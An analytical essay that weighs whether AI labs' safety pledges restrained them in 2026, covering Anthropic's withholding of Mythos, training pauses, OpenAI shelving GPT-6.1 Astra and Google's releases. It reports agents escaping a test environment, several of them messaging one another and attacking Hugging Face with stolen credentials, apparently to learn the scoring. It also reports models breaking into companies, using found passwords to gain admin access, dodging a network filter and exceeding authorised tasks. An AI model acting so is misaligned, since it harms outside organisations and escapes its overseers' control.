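In October, while defending Anthropic's record on X, Amodei said that with this decision the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). That is plausible as far as customers are concerned. But the restriction didn't stop Anthropic from using Mythos in its own research, and Amodei himself says the greatest danger comes from what labs do with their models internally.

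Outsiders could see the restriction from April, and Anthropic's competitors Google and Microsoft could try the model. For the two months before that, the only evidence is Amodei's word, given eight months later. Tech Trenches also notes that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

Whether Anthropic would have held Mythos back anyway is harder to judge. It was short of computing power that spring. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* points out that three days before the announcement, Anthropic had stopped subscribers from using their plans with outside agent software, and that its website had been available only 98.73 per cent of the time over the previous 90 days, which amounts to more than a day of downtime. Offering a very large model to everyone would have made the shortage worse. Zvi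 replies that Anthropic had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs and won the cooperation of the biggest technology and security firms, so a false claim about the danger would quickly have backfired. Both can be right, since the danger was real and the shortage meant that Anthropic gave up less by holding Mythos back than it seems.

Any restraint Anthropic showed with Mythos probably had little to do with a pledge. In the same month that it first had Mythos, Anthropic dropped its promise to halt work on models that outpaced its safeguards, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

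There is some evidence that rivals copied Anthropic's approach. In April, OpenAI said it would release a cybersecurity product, then in development, only to a small group of partners. In November, Google offered the security version of a new Gemini model only to vetted professionals. But these companies had their own reasons to keep hacking tools away from criminals, and Big Technology wonders whether "most dangerous" had just become a way to advertise "most powerful". No one held back a general-purpose model because Anthropic had. Meta launched Muse Spark, a weaker model, the day after the Mythos announcement.

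Anthropic could withhold Mythos without losing customers to an equivalent model, because nobody else was selling one. By October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. If Anthropic had still been withholding Mythos by then, it would have been giving up sales to protect the public from capabilities close to those already available elsewhere.

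### The pauses after the agents' intrusions

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It seems they were trying to find out how the test was scored.

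OpenAI needed at least a week to trace the attack to itself, even with full access to its own systems. A rival lab in a group of partners, without that access, could hardly expect to be quicker.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, and on 3 September it began rolling out its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Astra was not involved in the attack. Delaying training by two weeks sets a frontier lab back, but only slightly if the flagship still comes out days after work resumes.

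Anthropic disclosed a pause about two weeks after OpenAI did. It had found in July that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by the time Anthropic told anyone, so no rival could have matched the pause while it lasted.

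Somebody had mistakenly left the test environment for Anthropic's models connected to the internet, so they had not broken out in the way OpenAI's had. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports from Anthropic's prospectus that four models reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. One of them, an early version still working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator of another company's system. It then changed settings and opened somebody's personal data. Anthropic said it had found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight.

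Anthropic was probably not following OpenAI when it paused some AI training, although Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, calls it the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks and was largely over by the end of August, so it had probably begun before OpenAI announced anything.

OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident at the company itself. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that this triggered the pause, while the Associated Press links the pause to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then stopped other work in which its most capable models use tools. It said it would resume when it was confident in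 additional safeguards, which left the timing to OpenAI alone.

The three pauses are weak evidence that pledges restrained anyone. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and its own staff, whatever it has promised its rivals. Still, all three pauses were sensible, and a company indifferent to safety might have done less.

### Two models held back

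OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the tasks it was authorised to do. KTVU adds that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

This was a bigger and more visible sacrifice than any of the training pauses. OpenAI gave up a launch when, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5 to answer Astra's success. Anyone could check in October that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't on sale. It is less clear that safety was the only reason. Customers give these models access to their files and accounts, so a model that strays beyond its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one.

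No rival paused in return. Google introduced the first of its Gemini 4 models within three days, and Anthropic updated its top models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November.

Much less is known about Meta's delay. Zuckerberg said in September that the company had held up a Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. On 5 August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model broke into another company during a security test, so the delay may be another case of a lab pausing after its own incident. Without the original launch date, outsiders can't tell how long the delay was.

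### The dispute over the six-week delay

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, the step that looks most like a lab pacing itself. Lotz reports Amodei's statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to set up computer systems that better protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, from thieves. Amodei presents the delay and other measures, such as the 14-day waiting period, as first steps towards following his proposed law voluntarily.

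He calls six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six- to twelve-month lead over China. Delaying a model also delays income. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old.

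The six weeks assumed in this arithmetic are the most Anthropic could lose unless it extends the delay, because pretraining is only one stage of development. Researchers can go on improving existing models and preparing the next run, and the company can use the idle chips for other work. The delay still set Anthropic back, since capabilities research lost the staff who were moved to safety projects, but it is hard to say by how much.

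Tech Trenches first objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. This is a serious flaw in a step meant to reassure rivals, because companies often miss their own schedules and could relabel any delay as caution. But "nobody" is probably too strong. METR's researchers were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast its research was going, and may well have seen the training schedule or could have asked for it. A statement from METR confirming the planned date would answer the objection, but none is public.

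The second objection is that the news was old, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. NDTV's account suggests the pause was over by then, but Tech Trenches quotes the filing as describing a recent decision to hold back the first stage of training "for more than a month". That fits the six weeks from November to January, and the delay in the prospectus is almost certainly the same one.

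The prospectus helps Anthropic in one way, by putting the decision on record before the original starting date in a document where a false statement can lead to legal liability. Anthropic therefore did not invent the delay at the end of November to go with an essay, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company did move something.

The reason given for the delay in October also hurts Anthropic's case, because it was narrower than the one given in November. In October, investors read that the delay would protect the company's weights and intellectual property from theft. In November, Amodei added better alignment as a reason and offered the delay as a demonstration of his principles for pacing. Preventing theft is good for safety, since a stolen model has no safeguards its owner can enforce, but any company would want to protect such a valuable asset. A rival reading both documents could reasonably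 conclude that Anthropic would have waited anyway.

Anthropic also told investors not to expect much pacing from it alone. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own, but that the rest has to happen across the industry. On his reading, the core of the business plan is recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yeni Şafak quotes a warning in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. A six-week delay is compatible with what Anthropic told investors, but a much longer one that no rival joined would be hard to reconcile with it.

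The third objection is that product releases continued. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos came out ten days before the listing. Anthropic answered in the Opus 5.5 launch announcement, quoted by Dagens PS, that its call for a calmer pace was largely about models that can fully automate AI research, not today's models. It expects labs to be able to train such models soon.

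That answer is consistent, and it explains why the company would delay the next training run while selling the models it already has. It also leaves Anthropic to decide which model is the first that counts. The record on releases is mixed. Scripps News reports that Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models, accepting what Amodei calls "costly delays", but has also updated its best models. Tech Trenches describes the pause as covering only some newer models, until the filters that catch misuse improve.

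The rise in the company's share price is very weak evidence about how much it sacrificed by delaying. The Associated Press reports that the shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, and critics also argue that investors would have sold if the delay had been a sacrifice. But investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, and a large index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy.

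By 4 December no rival had announced a matching delay. Four days is too short to conclude that none will, but Anthropic asked for nothing specific in return.

### Google's autumn releases

While OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic was postponing its next training run, Google kept releasing models. It introduced Gemini 4 Argon at the start of October, its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon late that month, and Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts Neon as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, including Hydrogen, a fast model for everyday use.

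This broke no promise Google is known to have made, though a rival that had just given up a launch could see it as a partner taking advantage. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed or releases, and its first deadlines fall on 31 December, six weeks after Neon. Google's Seoul promise depends on thresholds that Google wrote itself, and there is no public evidence that any Gemini 4 model crossed one without the required safeguards. Demis Hassabis spoke in favor of Amodei's plan, but that did not commit Google to act as if everyone had adopted it.

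Calling Neon an escalation is also odd. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* ranks it third on a leading index of general ability, just behind larger and slower models. It is meant for demanding tasks that customers run often, where Carbon would be too slow or too expensive. Neon didn't need pacing either, by the standard Anthropic used to defend Opus 5.5.

Rivals could more reasonably ask how often Gemini 4 Neon exceeds its instructions, the fault for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon for coding and science tasks* (2026) reports Google's figure that Neon acted outside its assigned task in 0.09 per cent of cases, or about one in 1,100, and notes that no one has independently confirmed it. OpenAI used its own tests for Astra, so the two models cannot be compared. Google may have released a model that exceeds its instructions much less often than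 Astra, or a similar model that it tested less strictly.

Google's conduct in an earlier episode gives partners more to complain about. On 18 September it reported that Gemini had hacked into three companies during a security test in May. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found passwords and other credentials in a public repository. KTVU notes that Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, although other labs had published similar incidents in July and August. A partner relying on Google's public disclosures would have waited about four months to learn of the hacks. Google may have warned other members of the Frontier Model Forum sooner, under their unpublished sharing agreement, but no public source confirms this.

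### Did one lab stop another?

No lab is publicly known to have stopped training or withheld a model in 2026 because a rival threatened it or reviewed its work. Each pause with a known trigger followed the lab's own incident, tests or forecast of the danger.

Rivals did influence each other in milder ways. Altman matched Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators, though with narrower access than he had promised. Nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins. It then paused part of its training. The dates suggest that OpenAI's admission prompted the review. If so, it indirectly led to the pause, much as in the coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed, except that nobody had agreed to it and Anthropic stopped because of what it found in its own records.

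Outsiders other than rival labs had more effect than the rivals did. Hugging Face raised the alarm about the July attack, and a newspaper got Google to disclose its break-ins. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Next Web's timeline includes that withdrawal, and also shows Anthropic calling for a coordinated slowdown and then releasing its most powerful model anyway.

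Labs may have pressed each other in private. A chief executive who talked a rival out of a training run would have little reason to announce it, especially given the antitrust risk, and the rival would have even less. But none of the labs had accepted a common limit on training or release, so a lab that wanted to threaten another over its pace could not cite a broken promise.
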